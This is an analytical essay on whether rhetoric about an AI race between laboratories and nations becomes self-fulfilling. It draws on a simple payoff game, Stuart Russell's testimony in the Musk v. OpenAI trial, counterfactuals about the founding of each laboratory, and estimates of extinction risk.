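In late 2017, two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a short paper about how people were starting to describe AI. They noted that talk of a race reflected "real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and countries such as China were announcing ambitious goals. They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, namely that developers might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict might become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

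Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. A Transformer article quotes him calling the race between the US and China for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The article is based largely on a paper he wrote with the article's author and two others. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had made a similar argument about governments, that the "arms race" narrative rested on a mistaken view of AI's risks and introduced new ones.

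A simple game shows when a prophecy like this can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to hold back or race, and one of them scores the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| The laboratory's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

This laboratory would rather hold back if its rival does, but doesn't want to be the only one waiting. If p is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p. Racing is better when:

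3 − 2p > 4 − 4p, or p > 0.5

A laboratory that puts the chance at 40% should therefore hold back, and one that puts it at 60% should race. If speeches about an inevitable race raise both laboratories' estimates from 40% to 60%, both will race, as the speeches predicted.

If the 3 were a 5, the laboratory would most like to win alone. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, so talk about the rival's intentions would make no difference. Race rhetoric is therefore most harmful when listeners are sincerely afraid and would prefer to wait, because people who mainly want to win would race anyway. The claim that race reasoning creates races is strongest if the founders were telling the truth about their fear.

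Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness on AI, gave some evidence that laboratory leaders feel trapped in this way. In a deposition on 2 December 2025, he said Hassabis had told him of concerns that "they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This is secondhand, and a chief executive has reason to describe his own choices as forced. OpenAI's founders had justified their laboratory partly as protection against Hassabis, but by this account the competition later made it harder for him to slow down.

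Russell told the jury that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, and that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big advantage. The second claim supports the fears of people in the race as much as it supports the race's critics, because such an advantage is a good reason to worry about a rival. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Russell confirmed that he was not assessing the company's structure or its specific safety policies. He cited, among other evidence, the huge private investment in AGI to show that companies have strong incentives to pursue it, but ordinary hopes of profit could explain that investment.

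### What would have happened without each laboratory

TechCrunch proposed a causal chain in which the founders feared that a single organization would control AGI, so they looked for capital to compete with it, the search for capital split them, and the split produced today's arms race. The last two steps need some correction. In 2017 the founders fell out over control of the new company more than over whether to raise money, and they needed so much money because they wanted to lead the field. The table covers how far each later step resulted from the one before it.

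| Step | What the earlier step contributed | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Musk a rival to fear | Altman and Brockman start a smaller laboratory, without Musk's money and phone calls |
| Microsoft's $1 billion, 2019 | OpenAI offered Microsoft a way to catch up with Google | Microsoft builds its own models, as Gates preferred, and takes longer |
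| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI brought the team together, and gave it results to build on and reasons to leave | The same researchers work at Google, at universities or at several smaller companies |
| xAI, 2023 | OpenAI's success and its break with Musk gave him a new rival | Musk develops AI mainly at Tesla, as he said he would in 2018 |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | OpenAI made Sutskever famous and gave him a reason to leave | Sutskever perhaps stays at Google, which fought to keep him |

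These guesses become less reliable further down the table, because a world without OpenAI would have differed in many other ways by 2023. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence also did not lead to one another's founding. People who had helped build or run OpenAI founded all three, so the argument depends mostly on OpenAI's founding.

The argument also depends on what passed from one laboratory to the next. OpenAI gave its successors trained people, proof that investors would pay, and someone to compete with, and it would have done so even if nobody had mentioned a dangerous rival. Race reasoning is well documented only for OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's founders probably distrusted Altman, but no disclosed document shows that they started a company to beat him to AGI. Sutskever has said that he left to pursue a research idea. Microsoft was afraid for its business. So one laboratory probably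 led to others, but it is less certain that race reasoning was the reason.

The usual reply is that Google was advancing anyway, with Facebook and Microsoft trying to catch up. After the verdict, Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told the Los Angeles Times that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". He was talking about the future, but the point applies to 2015 as well, since none of the evidence suggests that Google would have stopped.

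This reply is convincing about whether somebody would have built powerful AI, but much less convincing about when, or about how many companies would have competed to build it. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries". If that is right, removing one of those rivalries could have changed the pace by years. A delay of a few years might have given safety researchers time to catch up, and governments might have had fewer companies to regulate.

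In the slower world, Google would have had no strong competitor, which would have given it more control over AI and less reason to share it, and OpenAI's founders cared about that. Someone could reasonably prefer a faster race among several companies to a slower advance by one, especially if they think concentrated power is the greater danger. But that is a choice between two dangers, and the claim that Google was advancing anyway doesn't settle it.

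### Sincere, accurate and justified

Many arguments about the founders conflate three questions: whether they really feared their rivals, whether the rivals were as dangerous as they thought, and whether the danger would have justified building AGI. A founder could sincerely fear a rival and be wrong about the danger, or be right about it but care mostly about money. Even a sincere and accurate fear might not be a good reason to build AGI.

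OpenAI's lawyers tried to exclude Russell's testimony, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and arguing that worries about a race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case. The Midas Project, a civil society group, accused the company of hypocrisy, because OpenAI's Charter expresses the same worry and Altman had signed a statement on extinction risk alongside Russell in 2023 (The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* describes the dispute). The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the subject relevant and admitted most of Russell's opinions. The filing was embarrassing, but people can easily confuse a lawyer's attempt to exclude a hostile witness in 2026 with evidence of what Altman believed in 2015, and it reveals very little about that.

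The accuracy of the founders' fear depends on the rival. They were right in 2015 that Google had a large lead in money, computers and researchers. They had much less evidence that Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator, and nobody can check that prediction because no one has had the chance to use AGI that way. China is easier to assess. Transformer points out that China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led project would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

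That evidence makes a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017 look unlikely, though a secret program would not appear in published plans. The evidence is weaker for later years, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. An inaccurate fear can also become more accurate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US government published a plan that began by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it describes the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about.

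The most demanding question is whether the race reasoning was justified. Russell said in his deposition that the public would accept a risk of extinction from AI of around one in 100 million per year, similar to the background risk from asteroids. He contrasted this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25%, and said that several AI executives had given figures in the same range. Spread evenly over 25 years, a 25% risk is about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit. Russell stressed that these estimates are guesses, but even if 25% is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about a thousand times his limit.

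Founders who use race reasoning instead compare the risk if they build with the risk if a rival does, so they would consider a laboratory worth starting if it lowered the chance of disaster from 30% to 28%. By Russell's standard, neither project should go ahead. The founders can answer that his standard is useless to someone who can't stop the rival, and that two percentage points would be worth millions of lives. This is a serious answer, but founders rarely accept what follows from it. If building is tolerable only because nobody can stop the others, a founder should be trying hard to make it possible to stop them, and should welcome rules that would stop his own company too.

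The comparison also leaves out the people who would bear the risk. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer pressed the judge to let the jury hear about extinction, she replied that she suspected "plenty of people" would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. Plenty of people surely feel the same about Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. A founder may honestly and correctly believe that he is safer than his rival, but that doesn't mean everyone else who would have to live with his mistakes has consented.
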